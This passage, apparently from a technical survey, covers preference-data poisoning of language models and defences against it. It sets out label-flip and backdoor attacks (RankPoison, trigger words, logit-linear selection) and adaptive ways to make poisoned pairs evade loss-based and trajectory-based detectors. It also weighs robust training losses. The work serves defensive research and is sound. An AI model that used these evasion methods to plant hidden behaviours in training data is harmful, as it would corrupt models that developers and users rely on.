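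which is also the margin of an honest pair with feature difference $-d$. Suppose the only features are length and politeness, and a labeller chose the longer, ruder answer. Flipping the label produces a pair in which the shorter, politer answer wins. An honest pair with the same differences in length and politeness has the same margin at every checkpoint. The trajectory can reveal an unusual combination of features, but it can't reveal who caused it.

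In log-linear DPO, the attacker may also have several sets of flips that produce the same result. If two sets have the same total shift and each update uses the whole dataset, the model goes through exactly the same weights during training with either one. The attacker could then choose whichever set looks more ordinary.

These equalities don't generally hold for neural networks, where the shift changes with the weights. Two pairs that look alike early in training can therefore look different later.

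### How many pairs an attacker needs

If every answer's feature vector has length at most 1, then $d$ has length at most 2 and each flip shifts the gradient by at most $2\beta$. The attacker therefore needs at least $\lVert g^\dagger\rVert/(2\beta)$ flips to reach the target exactly. For example, if $g^\dagger$ has length 20 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the attacker needs at least 100 flips.

That minimum requires all the shifts to point in the same direction. If they were all at right angles to one another, the attacker would need at least 10,000 flips, because the combined shift would grow only with the square root of the number of flips. An attack on this model with few flips therefore needs pairs that push the weights in similar directions, which also makes those pairs easier to notice as a group.

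Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, studied attackers who add new pairs. They assumed that the attacker knows the whole training setup and can create a pair with any feature difference. For log-linear DPO with $\bar n$ honest pairs, their lower bound on the number of added pairs is

$$2\left\lceil\frac{\lambda}{2\xi}\Bigl(\lVert\theta^\dagger-\theta_{\text{ref}}\rVert-\sqrt{\varepsilon}\Bigr)^2\right\rceil-\bar n.$$

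Here $\lambda$ is the strength of the regularisation, $\xi\approx0.28$ is a constant, and $\varepsilon$ measures how far the result may be from the target. With $\lambda=1$, a distance of 10 and negligible $\varepsilon$, the attacker needs at least 360 pairs if there is no honest data. With 42,500 honest pairs, the bound is negative, so it guarantees no protection. Nika and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

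They also prove an upper bound on the number of pairs that the best attack needs, which grows roughly in proportion to the amount of honest data. This bound shows only that this many pairs are enough, and a better attack might need fewer. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* nevertheless cites their work as showing that an attacker needs this many.

A trigger can make the amount of honest data irrelevant. If no honest pair contains the trigger, the honest data doesn't affect the weights of features that appear only with the trigger, so only regularisation limits how far the attack can move them. If the two responses in each poisoned pair differ only in those features, changing the weights by a vector $w$ takes at least $\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2/\xi$ poisoned pairs, however many honest pairs there are. This fits Hillel and colleagues' view that the number of poisoned examples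 matters more than their share. The bound assumes that training converges, which may not happen in a single epoch.

Nika and colleagues also find that DPO becomes harder to attack relative to RLHF as the target moves further from the reference model. This comparison uses the same DPO lower bound, so it is also uninformative when there is a lot of honest data.

None of these bounds measures how hard the poisoned data is to detect. Several of Nika and colleagues' constructions consist of many copies of one feature difference, so a search for near-duplicates might find them without using training curves.

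### The trace of a successful attack

An attack has to change the model to succeed, and an attacker who only supplies preference pairs has to do this through the data. Such an attack therefore often leaves a trace in the dataset as a whole. An attacker who controls the training itself may leave no detectable trace. According to *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), this attacker can plant a backdoor that no efficient algorithm can detect, under standard cryptographic assumptions, and some versions need no poisoned data.

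Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, show how small differences can add up. Let $P_0$ be the distribution of honest examples, $P_b$ that of poisoned ones, and $P_1$ a mixture with a share $\gamma$ of poison. For datasets of $N$ independent examples,

$$\mathrm{TV}(P_0^N,P_1^N)\le\gamma N\,\mathrm{TV}(P_0,P_b).$$

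If 1% of the examples are poisoned and the distance between honest and poisoned examples is 0.2, the limit is 0.002 for a single example. It reaches 1 at 500 examples, so certainty is impossible with fewer. With more than 500, the limit no longer rules out reliable detection.

Even then, detecting an attack is different from finding the poisoned pairs. Suppose 1,000 pairs compare two brands of running shoe, and honest labellers split evenly between the brands. An attacker supplies 100 of the labels and always chooses brand A, so brand A leads by about 550 to 450. With an even split, the standard deviation of brand A's total is about 16, so a surplus of 50 is good evidence that something is wrong.

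But only 100 of the 550 labels for brand A are poisoned. If the pairs are otherwise alike, each has an 18% chance of being poisoned, and no score can pick out the poisoned ones better than random guessing. Deleting all 550 would remove 450 honest labels and leave only votes for brand B. The defender could instead restore the balance by deleting 100 of them at random, without knowing which pairs the attacker supplied, although about 82 of the deleted labels would be honest.

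This only works if the defender knows that honest opinion is evenly split. If 55% of people really preferred brand A, an unpoisoned dataset would look the same, and the repair would erase a real preference.

Even complete knowledge of the honest data isn't enough to detect every possible attack. Pichler and colleagues prove that if there are infinitely many possible examples, any detector that doesn't know the attacker's method does no better than guessing in some cases. With finitely many, the amount of data needed can still be impractically large. For example, there are about $10^{45}$ sequences of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000. By their formula, a worst-case error rate of 25% would then require about $10^{22}$ training examples, even if $P_0$ and $P_b$ are at least 0.9 apart. This figure is for the worst case over all attacks, and a repeated code word is much easier to find.

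Effective triggers may also be easier to separate in principle. Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, analysed triggers that shift every poisoned input by the same amount. The best direction for the attacker is the one in which clean data becomes rare fastest. If clean data doesn't vary at all in some direction, an arbitrarily small shift can work. Poisoned and clean inputs then don't overlap, so a perfect detector exists, but the defender still has to find that direction.

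Scoring pairs one at a time is least useful when every pair is honest. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (2026) introduces logit-linear selection, which plants a behaviour by choosing a subset of an ordinary preference dataset without changing any labels. The attacker describes the behaviour in a system prompt $s$, an instruction that the model reads before the user's message. Each pair gets the score

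$$\Delta(s)=\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x,s)}{\pi(y_l\mid x,s)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi(y_l\mid x)},$$

which measures how much the instruction strengthens the model's preference for the chosen answer. The attacker keeps the pairs with the highest scores. Models trained on such subsets, without the instruction, took on new personas or replied in a language that was absent from the data.

In lecture notes on this work, Syla and Li (2026) explain the effect with a roughly linear model of log-probabilities. Each selected pair pushes the language model slightly towards the instruction, and the pushes add up. The researchers also filtered out pairs directly related to the behaviour, so reading the remaining pairs one by one would reveal little.

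The subset as a whole can still reveal the behaviour. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) introduced SALVE, which searches for the system prompt that best fits a dataset. They tested it on preference pairs selected to make models flattering or malicious. For almost every model, at least one of three runs produced a prompt that clearly described the trait, while randomly selected pairs almost always led to generic prompts. Some runs failed, including one on the flattery data that produced only an offer to recommend a film.

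Hu and colleagues also mixed unrelated data with number sequences written by a model that had been told to love a particular animal. SALVE identified the animal whenever the mixture still changed the student model's behaviour. This supports the objection that an effective attack leaves a collective trace. A defender could use a recovered prompt to compute $\Delta(s)$ for every pair and delete the highest-scoring ones. That might remove the behaviour, but every pair deleted from a dataset built by logit-linear selection would have an honest label.

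## Adaptive attacks: poison built to look ordinary during training

Researchers usually test a detector against attackers who don't account for it. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows which score the defender will compute and chooses poison that will get an ordinary score. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) attacked linear classifiers this way, including a spam filter and one that sorts film reviews into positive and negative.

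They tried five filters, one at a time. One dropped the examples with the highest loss, another dropped those far from their nearest neighbours, and a spectral filter dropped those outside the data's main directions of variation. The other two measured how far an example was from the average of its class. Each filter removed 5% of each class, while the attacker added poison equal to only 3% of the clean data.

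The error rate rose from 3% to about 24% for email and from 12% to about 29% for film reviews, whichever filter the defender used. Older attacks, which were not designed to evade filters, failed in the same tests. Some data was much harder to attack, however, and a classifier that distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s was hardly affected.

The loss filter failed because it computes losses with a model trained on all the data, including the poison. Koh and colleagues chose a faulty model in advance and allowed only poison with a low loss under it. If the attack works, the defender's model ends up close to that faulty model, so the poison has a low loss there too. A version of the attack without this constraint reached only 10% error on email against the loss filter.

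The filters based on neighbours and spectra failed because the poison was concentrated in a few places. Poisoned examples that lie close together count as one another's neighbours, and they can pull the main directions of variation towards themselves. Concentrating the poison limits the attacker surprisingly little. Koh and colleagues proved that, for two common kinds of linear classifier with two classes, an attacker never needs more than two distinct poisoned examples, repeated as often as necessary. The proof assumes that the filter allows a fixed convex set of examples in each class. One of the two classifiers is logistic regression, and a log-linear reward model is logistic regression on the feature differences between answers. A similar result should therefore hold for preference pairs, if the attacker can write pairs with any permitted feature difference.

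The attacker in these experiments knew the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure. When the defender trained differently from what the attacker expected, the loss filter recovered much of its effectiveness, while the other filters did not. These differences included making a single pass over the data and using the logistic loss. Preference tuning often does both, but that offers no protection by itself. The defender benefited because the attacker expected different training, and an attacker who expects one epoch of DPO can plan for it.

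### Flipping only the close calls

Koh and colleagues found that an attacker who could only add examples with flipped labels did much less damage than one who also controlled the examples themselves. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *RLHFPoison*, nevertheless got a substantial effect from flipping labels alone. Their attack, RankPoison, is designed to make a language model write longer answers, which cost more on the many services that charge by the token. They tested it on LLaMA-7B, using the harmlessness labels of PKU-SafeRLHF.

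The attacker flipped 5% of the pairs. In each, the labeller had preferred a much shorter answer, and a clean reward model gave the pair a small margin. The small margin makes the poison hard to detect, because flipping a pair raises its loss by exactly its margin. The table gives three examples, and its last column shows the flipped pair's weight in the update.

| Margin before the flip | Loss before | Loss after | Weight after |
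|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 3.05 | 0.95 |

Under a clean model, the poison's loss of 0.80 is close to the 0.69 of a coin toss, which places it among ambiguous pairs like the two condolence notes. Its loss is about a quarter that of a flip at a margin of 3, but its initial weight is more than half as large.

Wang and colleagues chose small margins to preserve the model's safety performance, because a noticeably more harmful model would draw attention. They weren't trying to evade a loss filter. The table shows how well this worked. Its second column gives the share of prompts for which the model's answer was longer than a clean model's. The random flips were also limited to pairs in which the shorter answer had won.

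| Preference data | Longer than the clean model | Average length in tokens | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | – | 63 | 7.4% |
| 5% flipped at random | 57.1% | 74 | 13.7% |
| RankPoison | 73.1% | 86 | 9.9% |
| RankPoison without the limit on margins | 82.4% | 116 | 16.7% |
| RankPoison after a loss filter | 65.3% | 77 | 12.0% |

The limit on margins made the attack weaker but much less harmful to safety. An attacker who wanted to stay hidden would probably accept that. But the advantage over random flips depended on the amount of poison, and it disappeared when only 1% of the labels were flipped.

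The attacker didn't need the defender's reward model. When Wang and colleagues estimated the margins with a separate model that rates how harmful an answer is, the poisoned model wrote longer answers than the clean one on 75.7% of prompts, and 8.3% of its answers were harmful. But they assumed the attacker could see the whole preference dataset and flip any label in it, which a single annotator can't do.

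RankPoison poisoned 5% of the dataset, choosing those pairs from a group of low-margin candidates that made up 25% of it. A defender who knew the exact range of margins the attacker had used, and deleted everything in it, would therefore remove at least four honest pairs for every poisoned one.

The same method can plant a backdoor whose trigger is an ordinary word, which a search for strange strings in the prompts would miss. Wang and colleagues flipped only pairs whose question contained "How". The resulting model wrote longer answers than the clean model 70% of the time on questions that began with "How" and 54% of the time on other questions, so it had learned some of the preference for length even without the trigger.

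### A loss filter that made the model more harmful

Wang and colleagues also tried a simple defence against RankPoison, deleting the 5% of pairs with the highest training loss and training again. Poisoning had lengthened the average answer by about 23 tokens, and roughly 60% of that increase persisted after filtering. Two clean models trained separately would each write the longer answer about half the time, so the 65.3% in the table also suggests that much of the poison remained.

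The filter also raised the share of harmful answers from 9.9% to 12.0%, probably because it deleted many honest pairs that the model needed for safety. A clean reward model ranked about 30% of the test pairs wrongly, and each of those pairs has a loss above 0.69. Many honest training pairs therefore probably had a higher loss than a close call whose label was flipped.

This explanation isn't certain. The filter raised the reward model's accuracy on safety from 69.0% to 69.9%, which is hard to explain if it removed useful safety pairs. Wang and colleagues note that a more accurate reward model doesn't necessarily produce a safer language model, and the two-point difference could partly be chance. They didn't design the attack to evade this filter, so an attacker who did might do better.

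RankPoison picks pairs with narrow margins, while the DPO attack of Pathmanathan and colleagues flipped the pairs with the widest margins and added a trigger. A high-loss filter would miss the trigger-based poison because the model had learned it, and would miss many of RankPoison's pairs because their loss was never very high.

Choosing close calls keeps the loss from standing out, but it doesn't hide the direction in which a pair pushes the model. Influence functions, which Min and colleagues used to find flips favouring longer answers, might also find RankPoison's flips, but the defender would have to suspect that length was the target in order to choose suitable trusted pairs. Wang and colleagues had similar success with a different target, exclamation marks, which appeared in 76% of the poisoned model's answers and under 2% of the clean model's.

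### Detectors tested by their own developers

Developers of new defences often try to break them before publication. *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* (Gao, Bai and colleagues, 2023) does this for ASD, a method designed to separate poisoned images from hard clean ones. While training an image classifier, ASD sorts the images into a clean pool, whose labels it uses, and a suspect pool, whose labels it ignores. The clean pool starts with ten trusted images per class, and ASD gradually adds the images with the lowest loss.

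Since the network doesn't learn from the labels in the suspect pool, poisoned images and hard clean images both keep a high loss. ASD separates them by copying the network and training the copy for one epoch on all the labels. The loss drops sharply on poisoned images and much less on hard clean ones. ASD then moves the images with the smallest drops into the clean pool. When Gao and colleagues left out this step, accuracy reached only about 80%, compared with about 93% for the full method in the main experiments.

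This is some of the most direct evidence that learning speed can distinguish poisoned examples from hard ones. But it depends on the poison being quick to learn, so Gao and colleagues designed an adaptive attack to change that. The attacker had the whole dataset and knew the network's architecture but couldn't interfere with training. The attacker trained a clean network as a stand-in for the defender's, then tuned the trigger so that poisoned images would produce small gradients and clean ones large gradients, which should have made their losses drop by similar amounts. The attack succeeded 99.8% of the time without a defence and 1.4% of the time against ASD.

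*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a defence that relies on learning speed but doesn't delete any data. The defence attaches a small branch to an image classifier. This branch tends to learn simple triggers early in training, and extra loss terms discourage the main network from learning them too. The defender discards the branch at the end.

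They tried three adaptive attacks, all tuned on a surrogate and limited to barely visible changes to the images:

| Defence | What the attacker tried to do | Success without the defence | Success with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASD | Make losses on poisoned and clean images drop alike | 99.8% | 1.4% |
| Decoy branch | Slow down the learning of poison | 99.99% | 0% |
| Decoy branch | Keep the poison out of the branch | 99.84% | 0.01% |
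| Decoy branch | Make poisoned images resemble clean ones inside the network | 80.84% | 1.90% |

Both groups think the attacks failed because a trigger tuned on one network loses its special properties in another. If so, the tests never exposed the defences to well-disguised poison. Zhu and colleagues saw this loss directly in their second test, where the branch still absorbed the poisoned images early in training, although the attacker had tuned the trigger to prevent it.

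The comparison for the decoy branch also has a problem. The success rates without the defence seem to come from the attacker's surrogate, which was trained together with the trigger. In the first attack, the surrogate's accuracy on clean images was only 88%, whereas the same kind of network normally reached about 94% to 95%. A fairer comparison would include a fresh, undefended network trained on the poisoned images. If the attack failed there as well, its failure could not be credited to the defence. Gao and colleagues' undefended network had a normal accuracy of 94.8%, so their comparison looks sounder.

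Poor transfer may protect preference tuning less than it protects these image classifiers. The classifiers mostly started from random weights, while a developer often starts preference tuning from a public language model that the attacker can download. The attacker's surrogate could then begin as an exact copy of the defender's model. Differences in data order and training settings would still make the two models diverge, but probably less than two networks that start from different random weights.

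The attacker might also get poison into the trusted set. Gao and colleagues replaced some of ASD's 100 trusted images with poisoned ones. Up to three had little effect. With four, the attack success rate rose to 99.9% for the blended attack and 98.9% for a clean-label attack, although ASD still stopped the other two attacks tested. A developer who samples the trusted set from the same annotators as the main data could easily let poison into it.

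Hu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *DUP*, studied a considerably more powerful attacker, who supplies the trained model itself, a text classifier built on a language model. The defender uses a small set of clean texts to flag suspicious inputs, then trains the model to unlearn its responses to those inputs. The flags depend partly on how the model's internal representation of a text changes from layer to layer, which is a different kind of trajectory from a loss recorded during training.

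The adaptive attacker trained the model to represent poisoned texts much like clean ones. In a test on BERT with film reviews, this raised the attack success rate after the defence from 5.8% to 12.3% for a trigger based on biblical style. For three other triggers, the rate stayed below 9%. The attack didn't have to transfer between models, because the attacker trained the same model that the defender examined. But someone who only supplies preference pairs can't add terms to the developer's loss, so the result is weak evidence of how well such a person could hide poisoned pairs.

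### Changing the training run to expose poison

A defender can change the training run so that poisoned and clean examples behave differently, instead of recording an ordinary run. In confusion training, which Xiangyu Qi and others proposed in 2022, the defender adds trusted images with random labels. The random labels prevent the network from learning what each class normally looks like. The trigger still predicts the attacker's label, because none of the trusted images contain it. The defender then flags the images whose labels the network can still fit.

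*ASSET* (Pan, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) compares confusion training with its own method, which lowers the loss on a trusted set and raises the same loss on the full training set. The two effects roughly cancel for clean images but leave poisoned images with a high loss. Both methods had 1,000 trusted images, but Pan and colleagues say confusion training needs at least 2,000, so their results may understate how well it works.

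The table shows selected results on CIFAR-10. The last row is for a network already trained on other images, in which only the final layer changed.

| Attack | Images poisoned | Confusion training: poison found | Confusion training: clean images flagged | ASSET: poison found | ASSET: clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 5% | 99.0% | 3.7% | 99.5% | 0.6% |
| Sleeper Agent | 1% | 95.2% | 5.4% | 96.6% | 0.4% |
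| Narcissus | 0.05% | 0% | 5.5% | 92.0% | 0.3% |
| Blended, last layer only | 20% | 0% | 0% | 99.2% | 0.1% |

Confusion training found at least 95% of the poison in six of the seven attacks on networks trained from scratch, but false alarms were a bigger problem than missed poison. For Sleeper Agent, a clean-label attack, it flagged about 480 poisoned images and 2,700 clean ones, so only 15% of the flagged images were poisoned.

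Narcissus, another clean-label attack, completely defeated confusion training with 25 poisoned images. Its faint trigger closely resembles the features of the target class, so random labels that prevent the network from learning those features presumably also prevent it from learning the trigger. Narcissus wasn't made specifically to defeat confusion training, but it breaks the assumption that a network can learn the trigger without learning the class. An adaptive attacker would look for this sort of overlap between the trigger and the class features.

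Confusion training's results also depended on the poisoning rate. Against BadNets, it found 24 of 25 poisoned images when they made up 0.05% of the data, but none of the 25,000 when they made up half. Pan and colleagues suggest that the method's settings suit small amounts of poison. Failure at high rates would matter less for preference data, where the attacks that worry developers most involve a few percent or less.

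For preference pairs, the defender could mix in trusted pairs with random labels. This would push the margins of similar pairs towards zero, while pairs with a trigger such as "SUDO" could keep a wide margin. The method would probably miss RankPoison, whose flipped labels teach the model to prefer longer answers. Length varies in the trusted pairs too, so the random labels would weaken that preference along with the legitimate ones. The method might also flag legitimate pairs that contain a rare but harmless string, because their margins could stay wide.

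ASSET did better on Narcissus, finding 23 of the 25 poisoned images and reducing the attack's success rate from 99.7% to 9.7%. It also wrongly flagged about 170 clean images. That was a false positive rate of only 0.34%, but the poison was so rare that only about 12% of the flagged images were poisoned. A simpler version of ASSET had worked poorly when the poison was rare or when the network learned it about as slowly as clean images. Pan and colleagues solved this by adding a first round that narrows the search to the most suspicious images.

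ASSET also relies on the trusted set being similar to the clean data. If the trusted set lacks a rare kind of honest example, little may cancel the increase in that example's loss, and it could look like poison. The pairs about a rare metabolic disease would be at risk again. An attacker could exploit this reliance by writing poison that resembles the examples the trusted set covers best.

### Matching a whole trajectory

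Koh and colleagues' poison only had to have a low loss under one fully trained model. A detector such as BaDLoss compares losses from many epochs, so the attacker has more to imitate. Its developers expect it to struggle when poisoned and clean examples have matching loss trajectories, which is possible in principle.

The attacker would have to predict how the losses on the poisoned pairs will change during the developer's training run, unless an honest labeller could have submitted the same pairs. Those changes depend on the order of the data, the learning rate, the value of $\beta$ in DPO and whether the developer trains all the weights. The attacker can train several surrogate models with different settings and keep only the pairs that look ordinary in most of them. This would probably leave fewer useful pairs, and together they would still have to be enough to plant the behaviour.

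Many detectors make this easier by reducing the trajectory to one or two numbers. An attacker who expects the defender to use AUM, the average margin over training, has to match only that average. Suppose an honest pair has margins of −1, 1, −1, 1 and 2 at five checkpoints, while a poisoned pair has −2, −1, 0, 2 and 3. Both have an AUM of 0.4. Counting forgetting events would flag the honest pair, which has one, instead of the poisoned pair, which has none. Combining several scores gives the attacker more constraints to satisfy, which helps as long as the attacker doesn't know how to satisfy them all at once.

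"Trajectory matching" can also refer to matching the path a model's weights take during training. *Label Poisoning Is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023) uses this idea to attack image classifiers by changing only the labels. The attacker chooses labels that make the network's weights follow roughly the same path as they would in training on ordinary backdoored images.

Matching the path of the weights doesn't hide the individual examples. An image with a wrong label can have a high loss at every checkpoint and still push the network in the direction the attacker wants. To fool a detector that uses the losses of individual examples, the attacker would also need to constrain the losses of the changed ones. Log-linear DPO leaves some freedom to do this, since different sets of flipped preference labels can have the same effect, but how much freedom remains in a large language model would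 have to be measured.

### What a convincing test on preference data would need

The earlier proposal for testing trajectories used a backdoor in HH-RLHF and several labelled groups of honest pairs. An adaptive version should start by confirming that the attack works without a defence. One team would prepare the poisoned pairs, and another would train a fresh model on them with its own data order. If the backdoor doesn't appear, the attack needs more work before anyone uses it to test a detector.

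The researchers should then check whether the poison looks ordinary in the defended run by comparing its scores with those of the hard and disputed honest pairs, since poison can escape deletion without looking like the average pair. If the poison stands out, the attacker should get another attempt, using what was learned. A detector that has withstood one failed disguise, as ASD and the decoy branch did, might still fail against a later attempt.

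It would help to vary what the attacker knows. In the most demanding test, the attacker would have the base model, the honest pairs, the training settings and the detector's code. Other tests could restrict these one at a time, for example by giving the attacker a different base model or only a tenth of the data. Koh and colleagues' results with changed training procedures suggest that such restrictions could greatly affect how well a loss filter works. If the detector uses a trusted set, the attacker should also be able to place a few pairs in it.

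A detector that an attacker can evade may still be worth using if evading it requires planting more poisoned pairs. Suppose an attacker needs 212 ordinary poisoned pairs to survive the filter, and the detector finds 90% of those planted. The attacker must plant 2,120, ten times as many as without the detector. If the attacker disguises the pairs and this makes them half as effective, 424 must survive. But if the detector finds only 20% of disguised pairs, planting 530 is enough, which is 2.5 times as many as without the detector. A published result should include the multiplier for an attacker who adapts and the corresponding false positive rate on hard honest pairs.

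The test should cover both attackers who can only flip labels and attackers who can write whole pairs. RankPoison would be a natural starting point for the first group because it already selects ambiguous pairs, but it would need a poisoning rate below 5% and a constraint on the losses in the actual training run. The experiments should also include single-epoch runs, where training uses each pair only once, which limits both the attacker and the detector.

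As in the earlier proposal, the researchers would finish by retraining without the flagged pairs. They should do the same with an unpoisoned copy of the dataset and measure the model's safety both times. Wang and colleagues' filter made the model more harmful, and a run on unpoisoned data would have shown how much of that damage came from deleting honest pairs.

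## Defences that do not depend on finding the poison

A developer can also try to limit the harm from poisoned pairs without identifying them. Some of these defences have mathematical guarantees that hold even if the attacker knows the defence, but the guarantees mostly cover small linear models. Limiting the influence of a few poisoned pairs also limits the influence of a few honest ones.

### Correcting the loss for random flips

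As noted earlier, random label flips make a model less confident than it should be. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, proposed a loss that corrects for this. Their method, rDPO, assumes that every label has the same known probability $\varepsilon<1/2$ of being wrong, independently of the others. For a pair with margin $m$ and ordinary loss $\ell(m)=-\log\sigma(m)$, the corrected loss is

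$$\hat\ell(m)=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m)-\varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

This loss is unbiased, meaning that its average over the random flips equals the ordinary loss with the correct label. If $m$ is the margin under the correct label, the recorded margin is $m$ with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and $-m$ with probability $\varepsilon$. The terms in $\ell(-m)$ cancel, which leaves

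$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\hat\ell(m)+\varepsilon\,\hat\ell(-m)=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2-\varepsilon^2}{1-2\varepsilon}\,\ell(m)=\ell(m).$$

The correction makes training noisier. For log-linear models, Chowdhury and colleagues' bound on the error grows by a factor of $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the fraction of preference labels that are flipped. This factor is 1.25 when 10% are flipped and 5 when 40% are. The bound shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs, so offsetting a factor of 5 takes 25 times as much data.

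An attacker doesn't flip labels at random. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs about medicines, where all honest labellers prefer the accurate answer, and 9,000 about cooking, where 70% prefer the shorter recipe. The attacker flips 800 of the medicine labels and leaves the cooking labels alone. The overall flip rate is 8%, and the developer knows this. If the model can learn each topic separately, and a share $p$ of a topic's recorded labels favours one kind of answer, minimising the rDPO loss gives that answer a probability of

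$$\frac{p-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

| Answer | Honest preference | Recorded labels | Learned by DPO | Learned by rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate answer about medicines | 100% | 20% | 20% | 14% |
| Shorter recipe | 70% | 70% | 70% | 74% |

The formula would have recovered the honest preferences exactly if the flips had been spread evenly over both topics. The flips are concentrated on medicines, so rDPO makes the model favour the attacker's answers more strongly than ordinary DPO does. It also overstates the majority view on recipes, because it treats part of the honest disagreement as noise.

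One response is to let the flip probability vary with the content of the pair, as *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) does, counting malicious relabelling among the possible causes of a flip. But the method's theoretical support depends on having the right model of the flip probability, as Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) point out in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*. In the example, the medicine labels look just like those on a topic where 80% of people really prefer the other answer.

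### Allowing for a fixed number of flips

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (October 2026) makes no assumption about how the attacker chooses which labels to flip. The developer needs only an upper limit $K$ on the number of flipped labels. The method, Trim-K, removes the $K$ pairs with the longest feature differences.

The guarantee covers log-linear models. Let $N$ be the number of pairs and $\delta$ the largest gradient shift that a single flip among the remaining pairs could cause. Whichever labels the attacker flips, up to $K$ of them, the average gradient differs from that of DPO on the full clean dataset by at most

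$$\Delta=B+\frac{K\delta}{N-K}.$$

Here $B$ is the error from removing the pairs, which arises even on clean data. The model's weights then stay within $\Delta/\mu$ of those that clean training would have produced, where $\mu$ measures the curvature of the loss. Knowing the method doesn't help an attacker exceed this bound, because flipping a label doesn't change which pairs the developer removes. But the bound doesn't cover attackers who insert new pairs.

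The guarantee can also be too loose to rule out a harmful change. If 1% of the labels are flipped and $\beta=1$, the paper's general limits on the two terms total 0.06. The model in its main experiment had 384 features, so $\mu$ can be at most about 0.0026 if training uses all of them. The guarantee then allows the weights to move by 23 or more. For comparison, an actual attack on 30% of the labels moved ordinary DPO's weights by about 31. Using the dataset's own feature differences would tighten the bound, but the tighter bound might still permit a lot of damage.

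That experiment used 160,000 SHP pairs and a linear model on top of a small, frozen text encoder. The researchers flipped 48,000 labels, which they call a severe stress test. The table shows the Kullback-Leibler divergence between each model's probabilities over 100 candidate answers and those of the clean DPO model, where zero means no difference. The regularised methods add a penalty for moving away from the reference model.

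| Method | Random flips | Flips on the longest feature differences | Flips chosen to reach a target model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| rDPO | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Trim-K | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Regularised DPO | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Regularised Trim-K | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |

When given the true flip rate, rDPO was the best method against random flips but the worst against targeted ones. Trim-K worked very well when the attacker flipped exactly the pairs that Trim-K removes. Against the targeted attack, it removed only 42% of the flipped pairs, along with about 27,800 honest ones. A quarter of the remaining labels were wrong.

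Regularisation provided most of the protection against the targeted attack, but it also keeps the model from learning honest preferences. On clean data, regularised DPO was 0.069 away from ordinary DPO. This drawback matters more when there is less poison. In a smaller test on HH-RLHF with 5% targeted flips, ordinary DPO was 0.015 from the clean model and regularised Trim-K was 0.039. With 30% flips, the distances were 0.120 and 0.071. At the poisoning rates in most preference attacks, the defence could therefore change the model more than the attack does. Measuring distance from the clean model would also miss most backdoors, because the test prompts contain no trigger.

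The guarantee holds only if $K is high enough, but setting $K$ higher than necessary removes honest data. Running Trim-K on clean data as if 48,000 labels were flipped produced a model 0.018 away from clean DPO. A softer version, which keeps the high-scoring pairs but gives them less weight, produced a model only 0.007 away.

Trim-K probably keeps many hard legitimate pairs. Two proofs that differ in a single line should have similar features, so their pair would get a low score. Pairs with very different answers are more likely to be trimmed, even if the model has only a few pairs on that topic. But keeping a pair doesn't help if the features miss the difference between its answers. About 35,000 of the SHP pairs had no feature difference, so this model couldn't learn from them. The encoder read at most 256 tokens of each prompt and answer together, so long prompts may have crowded out the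 answers.

A full language model could distinguish such answers, but the guarantee doesn't extend to it because the effect of a flip changes during training. In a test on a small neural network with eight hidden units and 30% targeted flips, regularised Trim-K ended up 0.115 from the clean model, compared with 0.141 for regularised DPO and 0.213 for ordinary DPO.

### Penalising wide margins

Where rDPO widens margins to make up for random flips, TPO holds them back. Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, designed the method mainly for models that will meet different users, prompts or preferences after training. For their poisoning test, they used only the part that lets each recorded label be wrong with a probability of up to $\rho$. Minimising the worst case gives the loss

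$$\ell(m)+\rho\max(m,0).$$

The penalty affects only pairs that the model already ranks as labelled. Training on such a pair stops widening its margin once the margin reaches $\log\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$, or 2.2 when $\rho=0.1$. A hard legitimate pair that the model still ranks incorrectly keeps its full weight, which is a clear advantage over deleting high-loss pairs. But a flipped pair that the model ranks opposite to its label also keeps its full weight.

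In the example of medicines and cooking, $\rho=0.08$ would give the accurate answer about medicines a probability of 26% and the shorter recipe a probability of 64%. The model would still prefer the attacker's answer about medicines, but less strongly than with DPO or rDPO.

Jian and Yang flipped 10% to 40% of the labels in a small benchmark built from emotional social-media posts and tested methods on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. Every method got worse as the flip rate rose. rDPO did best when the flips were random. When the attacker flipped the pairs with the widest margins, Dr. DPO did well at low rates and TPO did best at higher ones. Dr. DPO gives less weight to pairs with a high loss.

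Each method was tuned on clean validation data, which a developer may not have, and neither attack was designed to defeat TPO. An attacker who knew about TPO could concentrate the flips on one topic, as the attacker in the medicines example did. TPO's theory gives no guarantee against such flips, because its worst case gives every label a small chance of being wrong, and a flipped label is certainly wrong.

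### Certificates and voting

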